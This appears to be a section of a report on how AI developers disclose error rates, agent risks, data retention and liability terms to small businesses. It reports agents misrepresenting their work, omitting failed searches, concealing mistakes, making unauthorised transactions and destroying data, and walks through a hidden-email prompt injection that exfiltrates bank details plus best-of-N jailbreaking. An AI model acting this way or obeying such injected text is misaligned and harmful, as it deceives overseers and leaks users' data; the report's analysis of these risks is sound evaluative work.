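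The type of question can matter more than the settings. In a 2025 addendum to its GPT-5 card, OpenAI reported hallucination rates of 49% for the August version of GPT-5 and 52% for the October version on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions. Aigazine reports that 7.3% of GPT-5 Thinking's answers to the conversation-like prompts had a major error. These figures come from different versions of the model and use different definitions of an error, but any of them could appear in an advertisement or a critical news story as GPT-5's "hallucination rate".

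Later cards have mostly moved away from representative questions when testing factual accuracy. The GPT-5.5 card and the September 2026 Astra card used only conversations in which users had flagged an error. In the Astra card, OpenAI says it expects error rates on these conversations to be much higher than in normal use. The Astra test also measured whether the model repeats the mistake the user reported. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), the October card for two cheaper models, user-flagged cases are again the only subheading under hallucinations. August's factuality-heavy set was closer to ordinary use, but OpenAI explicitly declined to treat its results as an average user's experience.

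Accuracy has become a selling point. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑6 Sol and Luna* has a section on factuality. OpenAI also put a hallucination rate in Astra's launch announcement, and *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) used archived copies of the page to trace how it changed. The announcement first gave 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Later that day the figures were 2% and 9.4%, and by the next evening OpenAI had restored the original figures. Astra's reported advantage over GPT-5.6 Sol therefore went from about 66% fewer hallucinations to 79% fewer and back, though customers were using the same model throughout.

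OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points, depending on the exact version of the model, the software around it and the run. If so, that is a large margin for a rate of 4%. Anka Reuel, who led the study of 186 developers' reports, and her Stanford colleague Mike Hardy complained that Astra's card doesn't state the number of test items. A measured rate of 4% would be compatible with true rates from about 2% to 10% if there were 100 items, and from about 3% to 5% if there were 1,000.

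Yu and colleagues found that safety benchmarks typically report a single figure without a confidence interval, the range of true values that would fit the result. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, told Forlini that late changes to scores are not unusual. He would like companies to explain what changed in a test whenever they revise a score.

### How a user's circumstances change the result

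An answer can be factually correct and still be bad advice for the person who receives it. *Safe for Whom?*, by Kempermann, Macharla Vasu and colleagues, gives the example of someone who asks a chatbot how to get in shape for a big event and is advised to keep a moderate calorie deficit and exercise regularly. This is sensible advice for a healthy 27-year-old runner, but it could be dangerous for a 17-year-old who has just finished treatment for anorexia.

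To measure the effect, the researchers based questions about health and personal finance on Reddit posts and put them to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Professionals in health care and financial advice wrote profiles of imaginary clients with low, medium or high vulnerability, taking account of factors such as debt, illness and isolation. An AI judge, OpenAI's o3, then scored each answer twice on a scale from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), first for a generic user and then for a client whose profile it was given.

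Without a user profile, the answers scored about 5, or "safe". When the judge knew that the user was highly vulnerable, the same answers scored about 3, or "somewhat unsafe". The drop occurred with all three models and in both subjects. For users with low vulnerability, scores stayed the same or rose slightly, so a test that assumes an average user can understate safety for some people and greatly overstate it for others.

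Users can only partly solve the problem by describing their situation. In a second experiment, Kempermann and colleagues added one, three or five personal facts to each question. Scores for answers to highly vulnerable users rose from about 3 to almost 4, but a gap of about one point remained between the scores with and without a profile. The five facts that users thought they would mention were nearly the same as the five that professionals considered most relevant, so users withholding important facts does not fully explain the gap.

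The exact scores should be treated with caution because the researchers did not check the AI judge against human experts, and each group had only three profiles for each theme. The judge may also score more harshly after reading about someone's debts and illness, whatever the quality of the advice. The models date from 2025, so newer ones could do better. But the example of the runner and the patient is convincing even without the scores, and it limits what users can conclude from any single published figure. A developer could report results for several kinds of user, as OpenAI already does for under-18s, but it can't test every combination of question and circumstances.

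### Estimating ordinary use before release

Hard tests can also suggest a problem that does not appear when real people use the model. In its GPT-5.6 August tests, OpenAI simulated long conversations with users at risk of self-harm and adapted the simulated user's messages to the model's replies. GPT-5.6 Sol broke OpenAI's policies in 9.9% of its messages, three times the previous ChatGPT model's rate of 3.3%. But OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable responses about self-harm when it tried the model in online experiments.

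Both results could be correct. OpenAI made the simulated users deliberately difficult, and real conversations may rarely go that way. But dangerous conversations are a small share of traffic, so an online experiment might include too few of them to detect a moderate increase. The card has no figures for the online result, so it is hard to choose between these explanations. OpenAI said it would investigate the discrepancy and keep monitoring. A parent can't conclude from the simulated test that one in ten replies to a distressed teenager is unsafe, or from the online result that the decline was harmless.

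The GPT-5.5 card describes a way to estimate, before release, how often a model might break policy. OpenAI took recent conversations with GPT-5.4 Thinking, removed identifying details and discarded the last reply in each. GPT-5.5 then wrote a new reply, and an automated system labelled it. From the labels, OpenAI estimated that about 0.056% of GPT-5.5's conversation turns, or roughly one in 1,800, might break its harassment policy. The estimate covers the model without ChatGPT's other protections, so OpenAI expected the rate in the product to be lower.

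This is much nearer to what users need, because the questions come from users, in the proportions in which they ask them. OpenAI acknowledges several of the method's weaknesses. Traffic changes over time, and the conditions of a real conversation, such as the files and tools a user had, are difficult to recreate. When OpenAI tested the method by having GPT-5.4 Thinking replay its own conversations, the estimates sometimes differed significantly from the rates in actual use. The method also replaces only one reply, so it would miss problems that build up over a long conversation with the new model.

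The method is harder to apply to factual errors. OpenAI also used it to look for deception, and the results suggested that GPT-5.5 made up facts more often than its predecessor. But the company suspected that its privacy measures had produced false alarms. If software has removed a name or a date from a conversation, a reply that refers to it may look invented. Developers can usually check for harassment from the words of the reply, but to check accuracy they may need details that privacy rules require them to remove.

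Another option is to keep the hard questions and correct for how rarely they arise, as in the earlier comparison of two deployers. Yu and colleagues also include the likely cost of each failure and, in a rough calculation, put the annual liability of a medium-sized platform at around $10,000. A business could easily understand such a figure, but its accuracy depends on the estimates of prevalence and cost. Developers and large deployers are best placed to do the calculation because they hold most of the data on prevalence.

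### When an agent does damage

An AI agent that acts on a user's computer can cause losses directly, for example by deleting a folder or paying the wrong supplier. OpenAI tests for some of these accidents. GPT-5.5 scored 0.90 out of 1 for avoiding destructive actions, against 0.86 for GPT-5.4. In a harder test with long tasks, the agent had to undo its own changes without disturbing work the user had done in the meantime. GPT-5.5 scored 0.52 for undoing its changes perfectly, up from 0.18, but only 0.57 for preserving the user's work, up from 0.53. If these scores are success rates, the agent damaged some of the user's work in 43% of trials.

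OpenAI chose difficult cases here as well, so a business shouldn't expect to lose files in 40% of its tasks. But the result supports keeping backups and not letting an agent tidy up a folder that someone is still working in. A business can make that decision without an exact rate, because it only needs to know that this type of failure is possible and not extremely rare under certain conditions, which a challenging test can establish.

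Newer models have not improved steadily. The contents list of OpenAI's July 2026 card for GPT-5.6 still includes a section on accidental destruction of data. In its summary, OpenAI reported that the model was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended in coding tasks. For Astra, OpenAI then ran a broader test in simulated workplaces with email, web browsing, project management and sales software. The instructions were ambiguous, and similar-looking files and complicated permissions made mistakes more likely, but every task had a safe solution. The table shows how often the models caused unwanted outcomes with and without a confirmation policy, a set of instructions on when to stop and ask for approval.

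| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | Astra, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any unwanted outcome | 18.8% | 3.4% | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 6.8% | 7.4% | 4.3% |
| Disclosure of data | 14.1% | 4.3% | 8.8% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised message to an outsider | 12.9% | 1.7% | 8.4% | 1.4% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

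The columns with the policy are more relevant to customers, because OpenAI applies it by default, and they show a smaller advantage for the new model than the columns without it. For unauthorised transactions, the policy alone cut Sol's rate from 38.0% to 7.4%, a larger drop than the one from Sol to Astra under the policy, from 7.4% to 4.3%. This suggests that a well-designed request for approval can prevent many losses, which is useful to the many people who, YouGov found, would not trust an AI to act without their approval. Even with the policy, Astra still made some unauthorised transactions, though these tests were deliberately awkward.

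OpenAI also replayed more than 54,000 tasks that its own staff had given to Codex, its coding agent. Astra received about 53% fewer flags than Sol for misbehaviour of at least moderate severity, and OpenAI described the overall prevalence as very low. Because these were real tasks, the result is more informative about ordinary work than a test designed to provoke misbehaviour. But the work was software engineering at an AI company, and OpenAI warns that conditions outside the company differ. A florist who wants an agent to reorder stock would learn little from the result about how reliably the agent would handle payments to suppliers.

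Users also depend on an agent to report its failures honestly. In coding tasks that OpenAI selected to provoke false reports, Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as Astra. When a task called for a web search and the search tool was unavailable, Sol left this out of its report ten times as often as Astra. For an accountant, honest reporting may matter as much as the error rate, since staff can redo a search if they know it never happened. But as in the 60% example, the ratios don't give the underlying rates. A fourfold difference may be unimportant if both rates are tiny, and OpenAI does not expect the rates in the coding test to match those in actual use.

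### Tests by outsiders and reports after release

Outsiders can test the finished product, with its search tools and filters, on questions that ordinary people ask. In October 2025 the European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC published *News Integrity in AI Assistants*. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed more than 3,000 answers to questions about the news from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, with serious ones in 31% of answers, and 20% had major accuracy problems.

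Human experts graded these answers in 14 languages, which is a considerable strength. The 45% includes many answers with a missing or misleading source, so someone who sees only that figure might wrongly think that nearly half of the answers were false. Poor sourcing is a serious fault in journalism but may matter less to someone who wants help with a recipe. News is also a demanding subject because the facts change daily. The study did not test business tasks, and developers have since replaced the models.

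The British consumer group Which? published a test closer to household decisions in November 2025. It asked six AI tools 40 questions about subjects such as money, law, health and travel, and experts scored the answers. Perplexity came first with 71% and Meta AI last with 55%. One question, about how to invest an annual ISA allowance, deliberately gave the amount people in Britain can put into these tax-free savings as £25,000 instead of £20,000. ChatGPT and Copilot both failed to correct it. The overall scores also covered qualities such as clarity and usefulness, so a score of 71% does not mean 29% of the answers were wrong. With only 40 questions, small differences between the tools could be due to chance.

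Consumer tests like these are good at showing the kinds of mistake that people should look out for. Their main disadvantage is that testers can start only after release and may need weeks to mark the answers, by which time the developer may have changed the model. Outsiders could shorten the delay by running a fixed set of private questions on each new version, but the correct answers to many everyday questions change whenever a tax limit or a train fare does.

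Developers can continue measuring after release, when they no longer have to guess what people will ask. OpenAI monitors all of Astra's external use of tools for misaligned behaviour, such as exceeding its instructions. *“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model incidents* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the company also disclosed six cases in which its models had concealed mistakes or made up data, and set out how it would report such incidents in future. An account of a failure can help a business to recognise the same problem in its own work. But users can't work out a failure rate from six incidents unless the developer also reports how many tasks it examined and how thoroughly. Monitoring for misconduct will also miss errors that involve no misconduct, such as giving the wrong VAT rate.

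### What a firm can learn from its own trial

A firm can test a product on its own work instead of relying on other people's questions. Suppose it checks 60 answers and finds no mistakes. If the true error rate were 5%, the chance of getting 60 correct answers in a row would be 0.95 to the 60th power, or about 4.6%. At the usual 95% confidence level, the trial rules out error rates above about 5%, but nothing lower. If the firm uses 200 answers a month, the product could still be getting as many as ten of them wrong.

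When a set of trials produces no failures, dividing three by the number of trials gives roughly the highest error rate that is still plausible. The firm would need about 600 faultless answers, or three months of its work, to bring that limit down to 0.5%, the lower of the two old rates in the earlier example. The same rule applies when a developer reports a rate of zero. Astra's 0.0% for destructive actions would leave a possible rate of up to 1% after 300 trials and up to 0.1% after 3,000, and these limits would hold only for tasks like those in the test.

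Few small firms will check 600 answers, and the model might change before they finish. Between 6 August and 17 November 2026, OpenAI released the GPT-5.6 update, Astra, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, and an October update to the last two, then published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). A firm that began a three-month trial in August could have had several newer models to consider by the end. Business customers can sometimes keep an older version for a while, but people with ordinary chatbot subscriptions often have less control.

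A developer can run thousands of questions quickly and knows what its users ask. It could publish error rates for a few common kinds of work, such as bookkeeping questions with web search on, along with the number of questions, the range of uncertainty and the results of a human check on the AI grader. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 test and its replayed conversations suggest that much of this is feasible, although privacy will limit how well anyone can check answers that depend on customers' own documents. The rates would not be exact for any one customer, but they would make a customer's own small trial much more informative. If the published rate for bookkeeping were 3%, a firm would expect about two errors in 60 answers. If it found eight, it would have good reason to think its own work was harder than the developer's sample and to check more of the answers.

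## Data handling and responsibility for mistakes

A firm can learn something about a product's error rate by checking 60 answers, but even checking 60,000 wouldn't show how long the provider keeps them or who pays if one misleads a customer. An auditor could inspect the provider's systems to find out how long they store text. A commitment not to train on a client's accounts is a promise about future conduct. Who pays for a mistake depends on contracts and, if the parties disagree, on a court or an arbitrator. Testing the model can't settle these questions, but it can help with one data risk, which is that an outsider could trick an AI assistant into leaking what it has read.

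### What providers do with customers' text

In *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), Jennifer King and colleagues at Stanford analysed the privacy policies of six American developers: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All six appeared to train on users' chats by default, and four appeared to include children's chats. Some kept chats indefinitely. The findings about training are tentative because the researchers relied on the policies, which set out what a company allows itself to do. They also found that the policies often left out essential information.

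Anthropic was changing its default at about that time. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, reported that the company would train on chats unless users switched the setting off. Before then, it had used only the chats of people who switched it on. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* describes the new practice as using chats "if you choose to allow us to", whereas its *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) permit training "unless you opt out". Someone who had never opened the settings could conclude from the first phrase that their chats were not used for training, and from the second that they were.

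OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* describes the same default for personal accounts, but OpenAI does not train on business customers' content unless they opt in. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* forbid Anthropic to train on its business customers' content. Storage periods are on separate pages, including Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* for personal accounts and *How long do you store my organization's data?* for business accounts. The table combines the main rules. An API is a connection that lets a business build a model into its own software.

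| Account | Trains on customers' text? | Usual storage | Main exceptions | As of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, personal | Yes, unless the user opts out | Up to 30 days after the user deletes a chat | Longer for security or legal reasons, or if OpenAI has already removed the link to the user | October 2026 |
| OpenAI API | No, unless the customer opts in | Up to 30 days in logs that OpenAI checks for abuse | Some features store data until the customer deletes them; approved customers can have zero retention | November 2026 |
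| Claude, personal | Yes, unless the user opts out | Up to 30 days after the user deletes a chat; up to 5 years, without identifying details, if training is on | Up to 2 years for chats flagged as breaking the rules; flagged chats and feedback may go into training even after an opt-out | Terms, October 2025; storage, July 2026 |
| Claude, business and API | No | Up to 30 days for the API; saved chats until the customer deletes them, then up to 30 days | Up to 2 years for flagged content; 5 years for feedback | Storage, June 2026; terms, November 2026 |

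The type of account matters more here than the choice of company. A small firm can easily end up on consumer terms by mistake, because Anthropic applies them to Claude Pro even when an organisation uses it. If the dental practice's manager buys a Pro subscription and pastes in patients' letters, Anthropic may train on them unless the manager has changed the setting. Anthropic would not be allowed to train on the same letters if the manager sent them through a business account.

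Opting out later has limited effect. OpenAI promises not to train on new conversations after a user opts out. Anthropic also excludes earlier chats from future training, but it cannot remove them from models it has already trained. The "private datasets" vaguely mentioned in the Fable 5.1 system card could include customers' chats, since Anthropic's terms allow it to use them, but the terms do not show whether any went into that model.

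People may also read the text. OpenAI allows a limited number of staff and contractors to see personal users' content to investigate abuse, provide support, handle legal matters or, unless the user has opted out, improve models. It logs this access and advises users: "Please do not enter sensitive information that you would not want reviewed". An accountant would find this sensible advice hard to follow, since much of their work involves sensitive information.

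The Federation of Small Businesses' list for a model card includes the location of the data, which is also complicated. OpenAI stores personal users' content in the United States and elsewhere. API customers can ask for storage in a particular region, but OpenAI charges 10% more for this with eligible models released since 5 March 2026, and customers need its approval for regions outside the United States. If a British business gets approval, OpenAI can store its content in the United Kingdom but may still process it elsewhere. A card entry reading "UK storage available" would therefore be true but could mislead a firm whose clients had asked it to keep their data in the country.

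### Hidden instructions in emails and web pages

Prompt injection is the data risk that developers can test most directly. Suppose a bookkeeper asks an assistant to go through the week's emails and list unpaid invoices. One email contains a line that the bookkeeper cannot see because it is in white text on a white background. It tells the assistant to find the firm's bank details and put them in a web address that an attacker controls. Because the model receives both the bookkeeper's request and the hidden line as text, it may treat the line as part of its task and open the address, which sends the details to the attacker.

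The leak requires an assistant that can read private material, take in text from strangers and send information out. A firm can prevent this leak by removing any one of these abilities, though that makes the assistant less useful. For instance, the firm could let the assistant read emails but not open web pages or send messages.

To test a model, developers plant such instructions in emails, files and web pages and count how often it obeys them. Newer models do not always resist these attacks better. Astra did better than its predecessor, but Mythos 5 did worse than the model before it.

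The success rate of these attacks also means something different from an ordinary error rate, because an attacker decides how often to try. If a hidden instruction works once in 1,000 attempts, a firm that receives one such email faces little risk, but an attacker who sends it to 20,000 firms can expect about 20 leaks. Attackers can also keep rewording the instruction until it works, so a test with a fixed set of messages may understate the danger.

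Even a model that resisted every hidden instruction would leave the data exposed in other ways. When a user connects an assistant to a calendar, a shop or an accounting program, the assistant sends some of the user's text to the company that runs that service. OpenAI warns API customers that outside services apply their own retention policies to the data they receive. Anthropic's consumer terms make users responsible for all "Actions", the steps Claude takes on their behalf, and warn that these may not work as intended. If a hidden instruction led Claude to email a client's file to a stranger, the user would be in a weak position under those terms, even though the attacker caused the leak and a more resistant model might have prevented it.

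### Thirty days of records for Fable 5

Anthropic's 30-day retention rule replaced zero data retention for its most capable models. Under zero data retention, Anthropic did not store some businesses' prompts or the model's answers. When it launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, Anthropic announced that the rule would also cover later models of similar ability and traffic through other companies' cloud services. It promised not to use the business data for training or any other purpose unrelated to safety.

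The reason, according to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, is that some attacks become visible only when someone compares many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping one will get through. Each may look like an odd but isolated question. An espionage campaign can also consist of many small tasks that seem innocent on their own. A filter that examines each request and then discards it would miss the pattern.

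By default, nobody at Anthropic can read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can see them in certain cases, such as when an automated system flags possible harm, and a log that the reviewers cannot alter records each viewing. Anthropic deletes the conversations after 30 days unless its systems have flagged them or the law requires it to keep them.

The rule changed nothing for the dental practice's manager with a Pro subscription, because Anthropic already stored personal users' chats. It did affect organisations that had negotiated for no storage, and many of them objected. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes work with more than 100 of them, including large banks, on an alternative. The customer keeps the records in its own cloud account, encrypted with its own keys. Anthropic's automated systems search the records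 for signs of serious misuse or stolen passwords and send any warnings to the customer, whose staff decide what to do.

CX Today's headline, *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, overstates the change. In late November 2026, Anthropic's *Covered Models* still listed 30-day retention as the default for Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 and the matching Mythos models. Eligible customers could use the Fable models with zero retention for their own internal applications, but only for a limited time while Anthropic phased in the new system, and Anthropic could withdraw this option. The requirement still holds for most customers, with an exception for some large or heavily regulated ones.

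OpenAI had taken a different approach in August. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported that OpenAI was testing a system that would look for misuse across related requests and send the company only a narrow safety signal. *OpenAI Wants Enterprises to Trust Its Frontier Models With Sensitive Customer Data* (Willing, 2026) reported that OpenAI would not keep prompts or replies after processing them, and that its staff could not review them. But the companies differ less than this suggests. OpenAI's API customers must provide the system's storage themselves, much as under Anthropic's scheme. OpenAI may also end zero retention on particular models for particular customers after giving written notice. In cases of severe risk, its staff may then read content that its filters have flagged.

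These schemes weaken the claim that a provider must hold the records itself to detect attacks spread over time, because the customer can store them instead. The schemes work best when the customer is the victim, for example when someone has stolen an employee's password. If the customer is the attacker, warning them achieves little, which may be one reason Anthropic restricts who is eligible. Anthropic's explanations describe the kinds of attack that stored records can reveal but not how many have been caught this way, so outsiders can't judge how much keeping records for 30 days improves safety.

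Bargaining power also shaped the outcome. The banks' objections led to a new technical system within about three months. A two-person law firm might have equally strict duties of confidentiality, but it probably wasn't consulted, and it would have more trouble running its own encrypted storage, which its cloud provider would charge for. A clear statement of the default rule matters more to such a firm than to a bank with lawyers and direct access to the developer.

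### Who pays when a chatbot gives a wrong answer

The best-known case about a chatbot's mistake is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, decided by the Civil Resolution Tribunal in 2024. According to the decision, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario in November 2022, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to find a flight from Vancouver. A chatbot there wrongly said that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Its reply linked to a page stating that the airline did not accept claims after travel. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for two flights, applied for the refund within days and did not get it.

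The tribunal, which handles small claims in British Columbia, treated the case as one of negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that it carelessly made an untrue or misleading statement, and that Moffatt lost money by reasonably relying on it. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot told customers. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission". He held that the airline was responsible for all the information on its website, whether from a chatbot or an ordinary page, and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another.

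Moffatt won C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. Moffatt had kept a screenshot, which helped the claim. The airline tried to rely on its contract terms but did not produce them, so it is unclear whether a well-drafted clause could have protected it. Soon afterward, in a message headed *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Steve Hedley, a legal scholar at University College Cork, cautioned that this was a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. The decision does not bind courts in Britain or the United States. The tribunal also had no information about what kind of chatbot Air Canada used, so the case may not involve the kind of language model that developers describe in system cards.

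Still, its main point is persuasive, and a court elsewhere could easily reach the same result. Suppose the dental practice's chatbot tells 15 patients that a crown costs £200 less than it does. If the practice honours the quotes, it loses £3,000. If it refuses, a patient who travelled or turned down another dentist because of the quote may have a claim. The practice could not defeat that claim just by showing that the correct price was on another page.

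The practice would want to recover its loss from whoever supplied the chatbot. If it had built the chatbot itself on Anthropic's API, the commercial terms would give it little hope of recovering anything from Anthropic. Anthropic provides its answers "as is" and expressly does not promise that they are accurate. The customer must judge whether the answers suit its purpose and must warn its own users to check any factual claims. The practice may therefore have broken its contract if its website carried no such warning. A warning might also help the practice defend itself against patients' claims, but the chatbot isn't much use if patients can't rely on the prices it quotes.

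Anthropic also caps what either party can owe the other at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. A practice that spent £40 a month could recover at most £480 of its £3,000, and it would first need to show that Anthropic had done something wrong. The terms also exclude lost revenue and profits, and Anthropic would probably describe the difference in price that way. A British customer would have to try to settle the dispute informally and then go to an arbitrator in Dublin, which would make little sense for £480.

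The limits vary by company and product:

| Terms | Most the provider will pay |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, business | Fees paid in the previous 12 months |
| Anthropic, personal | Fees paid in the previous 6 months or $100, whichever is greater |
| OpenAI, personal (outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK) | Fees paid for the service in the previous 12 months or $100, whichever is greater |

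The last row comes from OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026). An undated version of OpenAI's *Business Terms* made the customer solely responsible for checking outputs and generally limited liability to 12 months' payments. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*, an automated summary by a service that tracks changes to such documents, gives the same limit. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* set a separate limit for products still in testing, the lesser of $1,000 and 12 months' fees. National law can override these limits, especially in contracts with consumers.

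Providers accept more responsibility for copyright. If someone sues a business customer because Claude's output infringes their intellectual property, Anthropic promises to defend the customer and pay the damages without the usual cap. The promise covers only paid use and has exceptions, including changes the customer made to the output and trademark claims over its use in trade. Responsibility may differ because the developer chose the training data, while the customer chooses whether to let a chatbot quote prices.

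Ownership of the output is clearer than small firms may expect, because both companies give the customer whatever rights they have in it, "if any". This settles ownership between the AI company and the fashion business that was unsure who would own an AI-designed T-shirt, but not between that business and the client who wrote the prompt. The terms also can't guarantee that the law recognises copyright in the design.

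A dentist is more likely to buy a finished chatbot from a small software company than to build one. The dentist's contract would then be with that company, and the model developer's terms would govern only the software company's claim against the developer. The software company might offer generous compensation for mistakes or none, and the dentist could not learn which from the developer's system card.

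### Insurance and European law

Insurance could cover some of these losses, but insurers have begun to treat AI as a separate risk. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI claims from general liability cover. That cover is mainly for injury and property damage, so the clauses matter less for the wrong price. A policy against professional mistakes is more likely to help, but the practice would need to ask whether it covers statements by a chatbot.

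In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make such claims easier to prove. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the harm. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 after failing to win agreement on it. National rules on negligence and contract still apply, so a claimant usually has to prove what went wrong inside a system that only the provider can examine.

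The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024) covers software, including AI systems, placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A person who suffers harm does not need to prove fault, but must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. Courts can ease this burden when the technical evidence is too complex. A company cannot use its contract to escape this liability.

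But the directive leaves out business losses. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, or the loss or corruption of data. It excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes and data used for professional purposes. If a defective AI agent deleted a family's photographs, the family might have a claim, but a florist whose order book it deleted would have to rely on the contract, with its cap and disclaimers. The patient given the wrong price for a crown could not claim under the directive either, because the patient lost only money.

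The main legal change in this area therefore does little to address the liability worries that small firms report in surveys. It may even encourage providers to focus mainly on preventing the harms for which they cannot limit their liability.

### Whether a safety document should carry these facts

The main reason to include data and liability terms in a safety document is to save customers time. To assemble the table of data rules above, a business owner would have to consult at least six pages from two companies, work out which type of account each page covers and notice the exceptions. An owner comparing five suppliers would have to repeat this work for each one. Standard headings would also make omissions visible. If one supplier gave a storage period and another left the space blank, the customer would know what to ask.

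However, a summary might be no more reliable than the pages it replaced. Anthropic changed its retention rule in 2026 and also revised its privacy policy that July. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Privacy Policy* recorded a further version in September. The friendlier wording in Anthropic's list of policy changes also shows how a short description can differ from the terms even when the same company writes both.

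Another difficulty is that a card, like a privacy policy, might not be contractually binding. OpenAI states in its consumer terms that its privacy policy is not part of the contract, so a customer who relies on the policy may not be able to sue for breach of contract if the company departs from it, though a regulator might act. But in the undated version of its business terms, OpenAI promised that its services would match its published documentation in all important respects. Under a clause like that, a clear statement in a card might become an enforceable promise. That would help customers, but it would also give a company's lawyers a strong reason to keep the card vague.

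The objection about duplication is weaker for some facts than for others. Anthropic's 30-day rule applies to particular models wherever a customer uses them, so those models' system cards could include it, with a date and a link to the current version. Rules on training depend on the type of account and would fit better on a page for each product. A card could usefully include the liability cap and a plain statement that the provider does not promise accurate answers. For the dental practice, the most useful page would come from the company that sold it the chatbot, since that company wrote the practice's contract and chose the model.

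## What happens when disclosures are widened or simplified

A page stating how long a chatbot supplier keeps patients' messages helps a dental practice only if someone there reads it, understands it and can switch to a better supplier. Most of the evidence on whether people read, understand and act on disclosures comes from experiments with imaginary AI products and from older disclosure schemes for phone apps and restaurants. There is less evidence on how wider disclosure affects developers. The worry is that work on disclosures about data storage and everyday errors would leave them less time to test whether their models could help someone make biological weapons.

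### Labels in experiments

Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*, used an artificial market to test how a short label affects buyers. They paid 330 people to make 30 yes-or-no decisions about skin images, loan applications and hotel reviews that might be fake. Participants could make each decision themselves or delegate it to one of ten AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. Some participants saw only the systems' names, while others also saw an accuracy score. The researchers deliberately made the score imperfect by giving a third of the bad systems a high one, as can happen with a product that does well on benchmarks but poorly in use.

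Even an imperfect score can change which choice makes sense. If six of the ten systems are bad, a system picked at random gives the right answer 45% of the time (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.15), compared with the 55% the researchers expected people to manage alone. But four of the six bad systems have low scores. Someone who avoids those four chooses among four good systems and two bad ones, and can expect the right answer 65% of the time. If nine of the ten are bad, the high-scoring systems are one good one and three bad ones, and people do better on their own.

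Participants who saw the accuracy score handed over no more decisions than those who didn't, but they chose better systems when they handed one over. The improvement was large enough to offset a doubling in the number of bad systems, though it shrank when bad systems dominated the market. Another 30 people saw the score and a rating of each system's training data, which together identified every bad system. They avoided the bad systems, but handed over only about 58% of their decisions and earned around 20% less than they would have by handing over all of them.

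This is encouraging for a short card with an accuracy figure, but the experiment made the buyer's task easier than it usually is. A system that gets 15% of yes-or-no questions right is much worse than a coin toss, whereas a small firm may be comparing products with error rates of 2% and 4%. Participants also learned the correct answer after every round, while an accountant's client might wait a year to learn whether an answer was right.

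A certification mark gives buyers less information than a score. *Beyond Black Boxes* (de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments in which a mark certifying an AI system as trustworthy increased people's trust in it and their stated intention to use it. A mark that listed the principles behind the certificate had a stronger effect than a plain one. The first experiment had 128 participants, mostly in Germany, recruited through social media and direct messages. Seeing a certified system also lowered people's trust in systems without a mark, so a voluntary scheme could hurt a careful supplier that can't afford certification.

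A missing label does not always put people off. Pfeuffer (2026), in *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, showed 100 people imaginary smart fridges and voice assistants, some with a traffic-light label for trustworthiness. Better ratings raised people's trust, their intention to use the product and the price they thought it was worth. But people rated products without a label about the same as those with a middle rating. A supplier that expects a poor rating would therefore gain by staying out of a voluntary scheme, at least until customers had seen enough labels to wonder why one was missing.

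These studies measured trust and intentions, which is a serious limitation because more trust helps only if the product deserves it. In a separate experiment, as summarised by the AI vendor OwnYourAI, trust fell more sharply when a certified system proved unreliable than when an uncertified one did. The vendor attributes this to the higher expectations that certification creates. If that is right, a certification mark on the dental practice's chatbot could make patients lose more trust when the chatbot quotes a wrong price.

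Who issues a seal also matters. *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which seals generally had no effect on trust in an AI system, but trust rose among participants who trusted the issuer. Participants most wanted seals showing that someone had verified the system, although they understood these the least. A seal from a developer would probably do little for the three-quarters of Americans who told Quinnipiac they had little or no trust in AI companies' leaders.

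A label's effect also depends on what it covers. Scharowski et al. (2023), in *Certification labels for trustworthy AI*, interviewed 12 people and surveyed a representative sample of 302. They found that labels could ease worries about privacy and data protection, but were less able to ease those about performance. The FSB's proposed card is mostly about data and legal terms, which suits this finding, but the owners in the FSB's survey worried most about wrong answers.

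### Privacy labels in app stores

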